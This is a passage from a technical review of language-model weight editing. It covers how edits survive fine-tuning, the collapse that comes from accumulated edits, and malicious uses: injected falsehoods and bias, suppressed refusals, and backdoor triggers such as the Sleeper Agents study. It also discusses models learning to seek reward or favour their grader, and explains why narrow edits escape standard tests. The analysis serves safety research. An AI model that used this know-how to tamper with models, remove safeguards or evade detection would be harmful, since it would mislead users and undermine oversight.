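where p is the probability that the model reasons about reward, r is its average reward when it does, and l is its average reward when it relies on skills specific to that environment. If r is greater than l, training increases p. Suppose that improvements in reward-seeking carry over to every environment and that local skills carry over to none. With 1,000 training steps in one environment, both get 1,000 steps of practice. With the same steps divided among 100 environments, reward-seeking still gets 1,000, but each local skill gets only ten.

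In the post's simulations, a rarer starting tendency needs more environments before it wins. The simulations assume that reward-seeking gives an advantage on average and carries over at least as well as local skills do. If reward-seeking depended on local skills to earn any reward, the result could be different.

A trait has to appear in a model's answers before training can select for it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) tracks this selection with the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology in which a trait spreads according to its covariance with success. Success here means reward. If a share q of the model's answers has the trait, and those answers earn d more reward on average, the covariance is q(1 − q)d. If d is 0.2, the covariance is 0.05 when half the answers have the trait, about 0.002 when one in a hundred does, and zero when none does. In a constructed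 test, traits that accompanied good answers became more common even though the reward did not depend on them.

Evidence from full-sized models is mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI used synthetic documents to teach models that their grader and their users wanted different things, and found that the models sided more with the grader after more reinforcement learning. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model, and found no such effect.

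Emergent misalignment can follow from training on one subject, so the argument about variety doesn't explain it. But in both cases, training may favour a general strategy, even when nobody wants one, if that strategy fits the training signal better or improves faster.

### What applies to a computed edit

A rank-one weight change that alters a model's disposition can affect its behaviour across many subjects and still leave it coherent enough to give plausible bad advice.

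How many inputs the change affects depends on the method that produces it. Gradient training adjusts both the row and the column of a rank-one adapter over thousands of examples, so it can apply the change to nearly every conversation if that lowers the loss. ROME calculates the row, which determines which inputs respond, from the key of one phrase. It never compares a narrow solution with a general one, so it can't move from one to the other as the medical models did.

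ROME does use gradients to find the column. If the easiest way to make "blackmail" a likely answer is to push the hidden state in a generally malicious direction, the optimiser may do that. Every prompt whose key overlaps with the edited one will then receive part of the push, which could explain why single moral edits lowered accuracy on other scenarios. ROME also requires the model's continuations of the subject's name to stay the same. This requirement resembles the penalty that kept the medical models narrow, but it covers far fewer prompts.

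The return to the general solution also required more training on bad medical advice, so these results give no reason to expect an edit to spread over time without further training. The misalignment rates don't carry over to computed edits either, because they come from training on thousands of examples of a fault, and a computed edit may contain only one.

Training can sometimes confine a behaviour to part of the weights. In *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) sent the weight updates from detected cheating into a separate set of weights and removed that set after training. This could prevent even kinds of cheating that their monitors had missed, although they tested only small models and simple monitors. Someone editing a finished model has no such separate set to remove.

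The medical experiments suggest a test for computed edits. With a weaker penalty, some models in the post gave no misaligned answers to general questions at first, but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change. Someone who had edited a model to approve of one lie could likewise double the weight change and ask the model about unrelated subjects. As a control, they could do the same with a morally neutral edit.

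## What later training and further edits do to an edit

Developers usually change a model again after editing it. Fine-tuning it for a new task or editing more facts can undo the original edit or damage the model. Almost all the evidence concerns edited facts that contradict what the model learned in pretraining. One study of image models includes edits that remove unsafe content, and one study of repeated factual edits also measured refusals.

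### How much fine-tuning removes

Cheng and colleagues edited between 100 and 10,000 facts in each of several language models, then fine-tuned the models on data unrelated to the edits, mostly commonsense questions with fixed answers. They trained all the weights in some runs and used LoRA or DoRA in others. DoRA is a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The table gives edit success, as a percentage, for 1,000 zsRE facts.

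| Model and editing method | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B, MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 10.2 |
| Llama 2 7B, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 24.4 |

The paper's tables sometimes swap LoRA and DoRA, but at 1,000 edits the two methods differ by only about three points at most.

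Full fine-tuning reduced edit success by 5% on GPT-J and 74% on Llama 2, averaged over both editing methods and all three zsRE edit counts. On GPT-2 XL, it left MEMIT's edits intact but erased AlphaEdit's.

Fine-tuning seems to have removed AlphaEdit's edits almost completely. The edited model's score of 24.7% on zsRE after fine-tuning is only one point above the 23.7% that Suresh and Hariharan measured for GPT-2 XL before any editing.

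Models with more edits often lost a larger share of them. LoRA fine-tuning removed 27% of GPT-2 XL's edit success with 100 MEMIT edits, 44% with 1,000 and 68% with 10,000. Cheng and colleagues repeated six of the tests with HotpotQA, whose questions each require several facts. In five of them, edit success was lower than after the commonsense training, by up to 14 points.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a newer assistant model, also lost edits. Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned it with DoRA after 1,000 MEND edits, and the edit success rate fell from 82% to 63%.

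### Counting the edits that flip

An overall success rate can hide losses, because some edits that failed at first may start to work after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues therefore define an edit flip ratio:

edit flip ratio = edits that worked before fine-tuning and fail after it / edits that worked before it

Suppose 80 of 100 edits work. After fine-tuning, 10 of those 80 fail, but 8 of the 20 that had failed start to work. The success rate falls only from 80% to 78%, but the flip ratio is 12.5% (10 of 80).

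The measure is useful, but the published values don't fit the success rates. The highest ratio in the paper, 25.3%, is for GPT-J with 10,000 AlphaEdit edits and LoRA. Edit success fell from 89.8% to 50.0% in that case, so at least 44% of the successful edits must have stopped working. For MEMIT on CounterFact, the ratio was 22.4%, although success fell by less than five points from 99.1%. Cheng and colleagues attribute such gaps to failed edits that began to work, but fewer than 1% of these edits had failed at first. The two measures must have used different rules for success. One may, for instance, have given partial credit for an answer with some of the right tokens.

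### What replaces an erased edit

Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the original answer. Wen and Zhang (2025), in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tracked this process in GPT-2 XL. They chose 50 facts the model had learned well, changed each one separately with ROME, and then trained the model on ordinary web text.

Before one edit, the model's most likely answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 was "Microsoft", at 26%. The edit raised "Apple" to 99%. After two passes of training on the web text, the top three answers were "Intel" at 25%, "Nokia" at 15% and "Google" at 8%. On average across all 50 facts, the new answer also quickly became less likely, other words of the same category replaced it, and the original answer stayed unlikely.

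ROME therefore seems both to make the new answer likely and to suppress the old one. The first effect wears off with fine-tuning, while the second mostly lasts. However, Wen and Zhang had removed every training text that contained a content word from the prompt or the true answer. This made it a fair test of the edit, but a company's own training data might well mention Microsoft, and the original answer could then return more often.

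Cheng and colleagues report that when fine-tuning erases an edit, the model often answers with a more common word of a similar kind. In one of their examples, an edit changed the location of a man's employer from Paris to Philadelphia, and the fine-tuned model answered "London". Their other two published examples fit this pattern less well. In one, the model went back to its original answer, "India", and in the other it repeated a name from the question.

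Their CounterFact scores are further evidence. CounterFact only compares the new answer with the old one, so full reversion should return the score to its level before editing. After full fine-tuning, GPT-2 XL with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits scored 21.9%, almost the same as the 22.1% that Suresh and Hariharan found for the unedited model, so the old preference had apparently returned. Llama 2's score fell only to 48.6%, well above its unedited level of 20%. At nearly 50%, the model favoured neither answer, which looks more like the loss of both than a return to the old one.

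Fine-tuning can also make a failed edit work. One edit was meant to change a model's answer about an actress's mother tongue from French to English, but the edited model answered "United States". After fine-tuning, it answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits made together can interfere with each other. An edit that makes "Russian" likely for one person may make "English" less likely for another. If fine-tuning erases the "Russian" edit, the "English" edit can take effect.

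### Edited facts and pretrained facts

Fine-tuning can also make a model forget what it learned in pretraining, so Wen and Zhang compared the edited facts with 100 facts they had not edited. They fine-tuned GPT-2 XL separately on web text, factual sentences in the format of the edits, film-review classification, and question-answer pairs. In each case they trained until the model reached a fixed score, so that a model that learned slowly would not end up less well trained.

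Editing reduced the share of unedited facts that the model answered correctly from 100% to about 80%, and fine-tuning then hardly changed that share. Before fine-tuning, the model gave the new answer for every edited fact, but fine-tuning made it lose many more of these than of the unedited facts. A test on Llama 3 8B gave similar results.

At the start, the model gave the edited answers an average probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the right answers to untouched facts. High confidence in an edit is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

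How well edits survived depended on the format of the later training. ROME's and MEMIT's edits survived worst after training on web text, classification and question answering, but ROME's survived best after training on the factual sentences. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties a fact to the short sentence form used in the edit, so more training on that form helps preserve the edit.

Edits by MALMEN, a method in the same family as MEND, lasted about as well as pretrained facts in every task except the factual sentences. But MALMEN edited the last six of the model's 48 layers, whereas ROME and MEMIT edited layers between 3 and 8. Either the method or the location of the edits could explain the difference.

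### Which layers to leave alone

If an edit sits in a few layers, a developer might preserve it by fine-tuning only the others. Wen and Zhang found that when they trained only the layers after layer 40 of GPT-2 XL, edited facts lasted as well as unedited ones. They also edited layer 10 and then trained five consecutive layers at a time. Training damaged the edit most when the five layers were centred on layer 10, and less when they were further away. Unedited facts were equally stable wherever the training took place.

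Cheng and colleagues reached a different conclusion with AlphaEdit on Llama 2. The table gives their CounterFact results as percentages. The last column shows the average score on the commonsense questions after 1,000 edits.

| Layers fine-tuned | Edit success, 100 edits | Edit success, 1,000 edits | Commonsense score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.0 | 100.0 | 4.8 |
| All | 98.0 | 90.6 | 81.0 |
| Edited layers only | 66.0 | 57.8 | 65.4 |
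| Other layers only | 72.0 | 60.3 | 72.5 |

On these figures, training any subset of the layers erases more edits than training all of them, even when the subset leaves out the edited layers. Cheng and colleagues explain that a smaller set of layers has to change more to learn the same task.

The comparison is probably based on a mistake. The two edit-success scores for training all layers, 98.00% and 90.55%, are identical to the paper's scores for a different model, GPT-2 XL with DoRA. The paper's main results for Llama 2 are much lower. After training all layers, edit success was 48% to 66% with 100 edits, depending on the fine-tuning method, and 49% to 57% with 1,000 edits.

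If those scores belong in the second row, freezing the edited layers would preserve slightly more edits than training every layer, which is consistent with Wen and Zhang's finding. But Llama 2 lost many edits even with those layers frozen. The two studies still differ on how well freezing works, perhaps because Wen and Zhang tested one edit at a time and trained only a few layers far from it.

### Edited image models

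He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Robust is Model Editing after Fine-Tuning?*, tested whether edits to text-to-image models survive fine-tuning. They edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 to show more balanced numbers of men and women in six professions, then fine-tuned it on cartoon images or on photographs of particular objects and pets. They report that edits "generally fail to persist".

Their own averages are more encouraging, as most of the improvement survived fine-tuning. Average gender imbalance, where lower is better, fell from 0.77 in the original model to 0.55 after editing. After four kinds of fine-tuning, the edited models scored 0.49 to 0.61, while models fine-tuned without the edit scored 0.71 to 0.78.

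He et al. reached a more pessimistic conclusion because they counted any change from the edited model, in either direction, as a loss. Their largest "degradation" was for teachers after LoRA, where the imbalance fell from 0.53 to 0.24, an improvement by their own definition. However, the edit's results did vary more between professions after every kind of fine-tuning.

Edits against unsafe content held up less well. People judged the images that Stable Diffusion produced for 50 risky prompts. The edit reduced the number of unsafe images from 10 to 2, but after fine-tuning it rose to 5 with DoRA, 8 with full fine-tuning and 11 with LoRA. In FLUX, another image model, the edit reduced the number from 11 to 3, and it rose to 7 after fine-tuning.

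Part of the rise in Stable Diffusion may come from its separate safety filter, which replaces suspect images with black ones. The filter blocked seven images from the edited model but none after full fine-tuning or DoRA, so people could judge images that had previously been hidden. With only 50 prompts, the ranking of the three methods is also uncertain. These edits are closer to behavioural edits than factual edits are, but they remove content the image model learned in pretraining, not a disposition from post-training.

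### Why edits fade

Cheng and colleagues propose that fine-tuning overwhelms an edit. They measured how far fine-tuning and editing each moved the model's hidden states on 80 prompts. Fine-tuning moved them much further, across more layers, and in a direction nearly at right angles to the edit's.

This is weaker evidence than it seems, because half the prompts had nothing to do with the edited facts, and a good edit should hardly have affected them. When Cheng and colleagues plotted GPT-J's hidden states for the edited facts alone, the states from the original, edited and fine-tuned models were mixed together. They separated only on prompts from the fine-tuning tasks. Fine-tuning also doesn't cancel an edit by moving hidden states at right angles to it. If an edit moves a state by (3, 0) and fine-tuning moves it by (0, 10), the total is (3, 10), which still includes the edit's contribution.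 The answer would change only if later layers responded differently to that contribution.

Edits that survived had moved the hidden states further than edits that fine-tuning erased, so stronger edits may last longer. Fine-tuning was also harder to distinguish from editing in GPT-J, the model that lost the fewest edits, than in the other two. The same training settings can change one model much more than another, which could account for much of the spread in the results. Cheng and colleagues instead point to GPT-J's larger feed-forward matrix, which has 16,384 rows against the 14,336 they give for Llama 2, but that difference is small compared with the gap between losses of 5% and 74%.

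They also offer a reason for AlphaEdit's fragility, but the algebra of training counts against it. They suggest that because AlphaEdit writes its changes in directions that existing knowledge doesn't use, fine-tuning can alter those directions without making its own task harder. A plain gradient step changes a weight matrix only along the keys of the training examples, so if those keys have no component in the edit's directions, the step leaves the stored edit alone.

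Later training could still disturb an edit in several ways. LoRA starts from a random matrix that responds to all directions, including those the fine-tuning data doesn't use. Common optimisers rescale the step for each weight separately, which spreads the update beyond the directions of the fine-tuning keys. Changes in earlier layers can also alter the subject's key so that it no longer retrieves the edit. If an edit stops working, researchers could separate this last cause from the others by recording the subject's key before and after fine-tuning, then feeding the old key to the new matrix. If the matrix still returns the edited value, the edit is intact and the failure comes from the changed key.

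Wen and Zhang's more general explanation is that a model learns a pretrained fact from many different texts and probably stores it across many layers, whereas an edit changes a few layers using a single wording. Their results on which layers to train support this. If they are right, facts implanted by training on thousands of varied documents should also outlast ROME edits to the same facts, and a direct comparison would be easy to run.

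### Fine-tuning as a way to remove edits

A company that downloads a model may suspect that someone has edited it. Cheng et al. suggest fine-tuning as a remedy, and recommend training only the edited layers if performance on other tasks matters less. He et al. recommend full fine-tuning, or DoRA where computing power is limited.

The results don't support relying on fine-tuning either to remove an edit or to preserve it. Full fine-tuning removed nearly all of AlphaEdit's changes from GPT-2 XL, but GPT-J kept 98.7% success on its MEMIT edits after full fine-tuning. A company that doesn't know what the edit was can't check whether it survived. It is also unlikely to know which layers were edited, and training only those layers gave a much lower commonsense score.

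Fine-tuning can remove a false answer without restoring the true one. If someone had maliciously edited a model to give Apple as the developer of Windows Mobile, fine-tuning might change the answer to Intel. It would also erase useful edits along with harmful ones, so the company maintaining the model would have to retest the useful edits and possibly redo them. To protect these, Cheng and colleagues propose penalising changes to hidden states in the edited layers during fine-tuning, or restricting new weight changes to directions the edits don't use. They did not test either method.

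### Damage from accumulated edits

Further edits can do more harm than further training. According to Gupta and colleagues (2024), as edits accumulate, a model usually forgets earlier edits and other facts gradually, then suddenly stops working. Conference slides from the engineering company Bosch (2026) illustrate these two stages with a model that calls the Matterhorn the tallest mountain and one that answers "Mount Mount Mount".

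The overlap between keys helps explain this pattern. Suppose each edit makes a change of size 1 for its own subject and shifts the same unrelated fact by 2% of that amount. If the shifts point in random directions, they partly cancel, and their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The unrelated fact has then moved by about 0.2 after 100 edits, 0.6 after 1,000 and 2 after 10,000. Small shifts may not change a model's answers, so there may be little sign of damage until many facts have moved far enough to change the answers at around the same time. If the shifts point in similar directions, the damage comes much sooner.

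*Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) proposes a mechanism by which even a few edits could harm a model. It uses transformers trained on an artificial set of connected facts, so that the researchers know exactly how every entity relates to the others. Such a model can arrange its hidden states in a pattern that reflects these relations and use the pattern to answer questions it has never seen. The paper hypothesizes that an edit to one entity also distorts the positions of others in the pattern, which harms both recall and reasoning.

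Suppose a model places the days of the week in a ring, so that one step always leads to the next day. An edit that makes Saturday follow Tuesday can't fit into the ring. If the edit forces the two days together, the model may also make mistakes about which day follows Wednesday or comes two days after Monday. On this account, the damage depends on how badly an edit fits the existing pattern as well as on the number of edits. However, a model trained on artificial facts has a much tidier pattern than one trained on web text, so the effect may not be the same size in models trained on web text.

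Several methods, including AlphaEdit's projection, try to limit the damage. Bosch describes RECT, which keeps only the larger parts of each weight change, and PRUNE, which stops the edited matrix from stretching some inputs far more than others.

### AlphaEdit beyond 3,000 edits

Fang and colleagues tested AlphaEdit with up to 3,000 edits and found little loss of general ability. Suresh and Hariharan made up to 10,000 edits, in batches of 100, and tested four models after every 1,000. Scores in the table are on a scale from 0 to 1. MMLU consists of exam questions in many subjects, and SST consists of film reviews to be classified as positive or negative.

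| Edits | Llama 3 8B: XSTest (refusals) | Llama 3 8B: MMLU | Llama 3 8B: BoolQ | Llama 3 8B: SST | Llama 3.2 3B: MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 3,000 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| 5,000 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 6,000 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

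Llama 3 8B's refusals and general abilities both broke down after about 5,000 edits, but its general abilities began to fail first. By 5,000 edits, its MMLU and BoolQ scores had dropped, while its XSTest score was the same as before editing.

A score of 0.33 can mean that the model responds to every request in the same way. Suresh and Hariharan report F1 scores, which combine how often the model is right when it gives a response with how often it gives that response when it should. If half the requests are dangerous and the model refuses every request, its F1 score is 0.67 for refusing and 0 for answering, which averages 0.33. A model that never refuses gets the same average. Llama 3 8B scored exactly 0.33 at every test from 6,000 edits onwards, and edited models often scored 0.33 on other two-way tests.

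The edited model had therefore probably begun responding to all requests the same way. We can't tell from the score whether it refused them all, complied with them all or wrote nonsense that the scoring put in one category. The difference matters because a model is useless if it refuses everything and dangerous if it complies with everything.

The result also depends on a single model. The other three scored between 0.39 and 0.42 on XSTest before any editing, so they could already barely tell the two kinds of request apart. Suresh and Hariharan suggest that the similar final scores may mean such abilities are less sensitive to editing than knowledge is. More likely, all four models had reached the lowest score the test normally gives.

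### How many edits are too many

Suresh and Hariharan's results don't support one limit for AlphaEdit across all models, though they put it at around 5,000 edits. Llama 3.2 3B lost most of its score on MMLU within the first 1,000 edits, and its score on film reviews fell from 0.85 to 0.33. GPT-2 XL dropped from 0.62 to 0.14 on BoolQ over the same period, though it recovered by 4,000 edits. GPT-J didn't clearly collapse even at 10,000 edits, but it started with low scores on several tests.

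The standard editing scores did not reflect the loss of general abilities. After 2,000 edits, Llama 3.2 3B still had an edit success of 97% and a paraphrase success of 91%. Its locality score had fallen from 87% to 66%, but Llama 3 8B's score had fallen almost as far while that model's general abilities were still intact.

Part of the case for a limit at 5,000 edits comes from CounterFact, where edit success in all four models fell from at least 97% after 2,000 edits to between 48% and 49% after 5,000. It then rose in two of the models, reaching 69% in Llama 3 8B and 98% in GPT-J by 10,000 edits. Suresh and Hariharan don't know whether GPT-J's recovery was real. A faulty evaluation at 5,000 edits is a more likely explanation, because Llama 3 8B scored 0.86 on film reviews and 0.84 on XSTest after the same number of edits. It could hardly have scored that well if it had been as badly damaged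 as its CounterFact scores imply.

The effect of many edits also depends on the model's design. Qwen2.5 3B took 2,000 AlphaEdit edits with 99.8% success, and its locality score fell only from 84% to 80%. On Gemma 2 2B, the same number of zsRE edits reduced edit success from 11% before editing to 0.4%. Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward layer before adding it to the hidden state. AlphaEdit ignores this step when it calculates its change, so the change that reaches later layers differs from the one it calculated. Suresh and Hariharan think this explains the failure, but they haven't ruled out other causes.

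How the edits are applied may matter as much as their number. Cheng and colleagues report 93% success for GPT-2 XL after 10,000 AlphaEdit edits on CounterFact, while Suresh and Hariharan found 48%. Different batch sizes could produce such a gap, since each batch starts from weights that earlier batches have altered. According to Paper Notes' *The Labyrinth and the Thread*, a summary of a 2026 conference paper, four models stayed stable through 2,000 successive edits without AlphaEdit's projection, RECT or PRUNE, as long as the sequence of edits met a separate condition. If so, the projection may not be the main reason AlphaEdit is stable.

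The content of the edits matters as well. *AlphaEdit+* (2026) finds that AlphaEdit performs worse when new facts conflict strongly with preserved knowledge or are inconsistent with each other. Its method loosens the protection of existing knowledge where a new fact requires it, gives different weights to earlier edits, and smooths the target values when they conflict. It outperformed AlphaEdit on both standard test sets and ones built to contain conflicts, but it doesn't protect existing knowledge as strictly as AlphaEdit was designed to. Developers therefore can't decide when to stop editing from the number of edits alone, since 500 edits that contradict each other may do more harm than 2,000 that don't.

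## Edits made to do harm, including hidden triggers

An attacker who publishes an edited model may not need the edit to survive further training, because many people use downloaded models as they are. It matters more that the edit works in ordinary conversations and goes unnoticed. Most of the evidence is about edits that insert false facts, which contradict what the model learned in pretraining. Edits that inject prejudice, remove refusals or add triggers come closer to conflicting with a post-trained disposition.

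### False claims and biased sentences

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested harmful edits on five assistant models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. Some of the false claims they tried to insert contradicted common knowledge, such as "vaccines contain microchips", and others used rare technical terms, such as "osteoblasts impede myelination". The researchers used ROME, fine-tuning of a single layer, and a prompt that stated the claim without changing the weights.

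After ROME edits about common knowledge, Llama 3 8B gave the false answer to 90% of direct questions, 70% of reworded ones, and 72% of those that used another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines". Alpaca 7B gave the false answer to only 45% of direct questions. Stating the false claim in the prompt worked better than ROME on four of the five models, but someone who only publishes weights doesn't control the prompts that other people use.

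Chen and colleagues conclude that false claims about common knowledge are easier to inject than technical ones, but on direct questions the technical claims scored higher in 6 of the 15 combinations of model and method. Common-knowledge claims scored consistently higher only on questions that used another name for the subject, where ROME on Llama 3 scored 72% for common knowledge and 29% for technical claims. A model may not have learned a second name for a rare term, and in that case the edit can't carry over to questions that use that name.

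The biased edits changed answers that should have been "unknown". For example, one question says that a girl and a boy have joined a maths class and asks which is bad at maths. After an edit, the model answers that the girl is. After edits with ROME, every model gave the biased answer to at least 81% of the direct questions, but two models gave it to only 24% of reworded questions about gender.

Editing a single biased sentence into the model also affected its answers about other groups. Chen and colleagues measured this with BBQ, a set of questions about social prejudice. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3 8B's answers that they counted as biased, averaged over five edits of each kind.

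| Edit | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.8 | 29.6 | 68.0 | 59.9 | 78.7 |
| ROME, sentence about gender | 86.4 | 51.1 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 77.6 |
| ROME, sentence about race | 89.6 | 60.7 | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.0 |
| ROME, sentence about disability | 74.4 | 43.0 | 69.6 | 76.8 | 72.0 |
| Sentence about gender in the prompt | 63.2 | 29.6 | 68.0 | 64.0 | 77.6 |

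Chen and colleagues call this a "catastrophic" loss of fairness, but the scoring allows a different explanation. Any answer other than "unknown" or its equivalents counts as biased, whichever person the model names. An edit that replaces "unknown" with "female" could raise the bias score for every group by teaching the model to stop answering "unknown", even if its prejudices had not changed.

The results fit this explanation quite well. Sentences about race raised the gender score more than sentences about gender did, and sentences about disability lowered the disability score while raising the other four. A useful control would be an edit that replaced "unknown" with an answer against the stereotype. If the scores rose just as much, that would mean the model had lost its caution rather than gained a prejudice. This would still be spillover into a trained disposition, since assistants habitually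 withhold judgment on many subjects.

### The case for treating editing as a security risk

Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that editing poses serious safety risks. Their argument has four parts:

1. Editing tools are freely available, cheap, effective and hard to notice. One of their examples is MEMIT, which takes under three minutes to edit ten facts in a model with 7 billion weights.
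2. Researchers have already used these tools to inject misinformation and bias, weaken safety training and plant triggers.
3. Anyone can download a model, change it and share the new version on a public platform, which doesn't check how it was changed.
4. Users tend to put a false answer down to an ordinary AI mistake, and most of the regulations that the paper reviews focus on the original training.

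The third part describes an opportunity for attack but not how often attacks happen. Youssef and colleagues illustrate it with a hypothetical model that summarises news well but also contains political edits.

Youssef and colleagues also answer three objections. The first is that editing ruins models. They reply that improved versions of ROME avoid the known collapses. The second is that most people use proprietary models. They reply that journalists and organisations with private data often prefer models they can run themselves, and that the outputs reach many other readers. Employees with access to a proprietary model's weights could also edit it. The third is that unedited models already produce bias and falsehoods. They reply that edits can be more targeted, so tests that look for broad patterns may miss the edits.

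This reply is hard to reconcile with their evidence on bias. They cite an earlier version of Chen and colleagues' work to show that one biased sentence increases bias in general, but a test for broad patterns should find a general increase. In the table above, a sentence about gender raised the race score from 29.6% to 51.1%, which an ordinary fairness test would detect.

The evidence that edits are hard to notice comes from tests of other abilities. Chen and colleagues found that Llama 3's score on BoolQ fell from 62.4% to 61.1% after they used ROME to inject misinformation. Using ROME to make harmless corrections instead lowered the score slightly more, to 59.9%. These tests check whether the model still works, so a normal score doesn't rule out tampering.

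*EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests these premises more broadly. On three assistant models, ROME and MEMIT succeeded on 72% to 99% of false facts, measured on the edited question. But only 37% to 50% of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. General test scores again changed little after a few edits. A doctor who regularly asks about the edited subject might therefore notice something wrong, while a company that runs only standard tests probably would not.

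The false facts also had a limited effect on answers to related questions. Suppose an edit makes a model say that a company is based in Portugal, and a user asks who leads the country where the company is based. With ROME and MEMIT, the share of such multi-step questions that models answered in line with the false fact rose by only 1 to 5 percentage points. Mao and colleagues nevertheless describe a "strong impact on compositional reasoning". WISE had a much larger effect on Llama 3, raising the share from 13% to 48%, but it adds weights that an inspection of the model could reveal.

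An attacker can add more edits to cover more questions, but the extra edits may also change the model's other behavior. *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* (2024) found that even dozens of edits could weaken a model's safety on tests of toxic language and truthfulness. That might suit an attacker who wants to cause general harm, but it makes an edit meant to be narrow easier to discover.

### What else changes when refusals disappear

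Someone who wants a model to help with dangerous requests has to change its disposition to refuse them. In *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*, Halloran (2026) measured the side effects of doing this in six models, three of them reasoning models. Each model had two altered versions. Further training had weakened refusals in one, and a direct edit to the weights had suppressed the refusal direction in the other. The table gives percentages averaged across the six models.

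| Measure | Original | After further training | After a direct change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 74 | 31 | 32 |
| Wrong answers about common misconceptions | 53 | 62 | 56 |
| Summaries that contradict or add to the source | 34 | 76 | 33 |
| Instructions followed correctly | 66 | 36 | 67 |
| Exam questions answered correctly (MMLU) | 69 | 61 | 67 |

The two changes removed about as many refusals on average, but across seven tests of general ability, further training reduced scores by 13.4% and the direct change by 2.2%. The models therefore didn't need their refusals to follow instructions or summarise accurately. Much of the damage from further training may have come from the training itself rather than the loss of refusals, since most of the data was harmless text unrelated to the tests. A run on that text alone would have shown how much damage it caused.

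The direct change worked better on some models than on others. It cut refusals from 98% to 10% in Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 81% to 71% in a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B. Removing refusals also adds little when a model didn't refuse in the first place. The original Llama 3.1 8B already gave useful help with 98% of requests in a test about cyberattacks, and the direct change raised this by only half a percentage point.

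Halloran then fine-tuned the directly changed models on 243,000 examples of ordinary instructions, and some of their refusals returned. This is close to the experiment suggested earlier for comparing the theories of reversal. The result counts against a loose reading of elasticity, under which the refusals should not return, but it isn't decisive. Halloran doesn't report whether the examples included refusals, and one reasoning model ended up refusing more often than the original had, which suggests that the fine-tuning taught some refusals rather than restoring them.

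Safety training can also make a model's answers less faithful to a document it is given. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) compared versions of Llama 3.1 8B trained with and without safety data. On safety-related topics, leaving out the data raised faithfulness by 2.2 percentage points after supervised fine-tuning and by 7.5 points after training on preferences between answers. On other topics, leaving it out lowered faithfulness slightly. The study left the safety data out from the start, so the results may not apply to a model that loses its safety training later.

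### How long hidden triggers last

The best-known experiment on hidden triggers is *Sleeper Agents*, by Hubinger and colleagues (2024). As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises it, they trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Safety fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on prompts designed to provoke the bad behaviour didn't reliably remove it. Training on such prompts sometimes made the models better at recognising the exact trigger, so prompts that merely resembled it no longer produced the bad behaviour.

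Hubinger and colleagues trained this behaviour on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show that models become deceptive by themselves. They also used extensive training rather than a computed edit.

Later work suggests that whether triggers persist is much less predictable than it had seemed. *Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* describes a replication with five versions of Llama models with 8 or 70 billion weights. At first, every version repeated a hostile phrase whenever the trigger appeared. Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers mostly removed this behaviour in only one version. Fine-tuning on answers in the style of a pirate removed all or most of it in four, and the fifth kept it after both kinds of fine-tuning. The outcome depended on the model and on details of the original training, which sometimes had the opposite effect from the one in the 2024 results.

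Even when removal seemed to work, it could be temporary. When the researchers trained the pirate models to speak normally again, the response to the trigger came back. In some other runs, the response disappeared early in fine-tuning and returned later. A test that finds no response to a known trigger therefore can't show that the behaviour is permanently gone.

Whether a trigger survives later training also depends on the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* reports that training at a high rate can remove a behaviour that much longer training at a low rate leaves in place. For instance, 100 steps at the high rate may remove a behaviour that remains after 6,000 steps at a tenth of that rate. A claim that a trigger "survives fine-tuning" therefore means little unless the researchers have tried several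 learning rates.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied models that carry out programming tasks in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*. In three models, ordinary fine-tuning reduced how often the model responded to a trained trigger from 100% of test cases to between 7% and 20%. Later reinforcement learning changed these rates by at most one percentage point, which is too small to be meaningful with 100 test cases. One possible reason is that the reinforcement learning rewarded the models for solving tasks that did not contain the trigger, so the triggered behaviour never occurred and could not lower the reward.

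All these triggers came from training on many examples. Youssef and colleagues cite an editing attack whose triggers also survived fine-tuning, but results for edited facts vary so much between models that we can't assume edited triggers usually survive. Like an edited fact, a trigger inserted by a computed edit could fail if later training changes its key.

### Edits that oppose a disposition

An edit against a disposition may be less stable than one that adds a false fact. A false fact may need only one wrong word, such as "microchips", after which the model can finish the sentence. An edit that makes a model comply with a dangerous request has to keep working through a long answer. The request stays in the prompt and the answer adds more dangerous content, and either can trigger a refusal through the unedited layers at any point.

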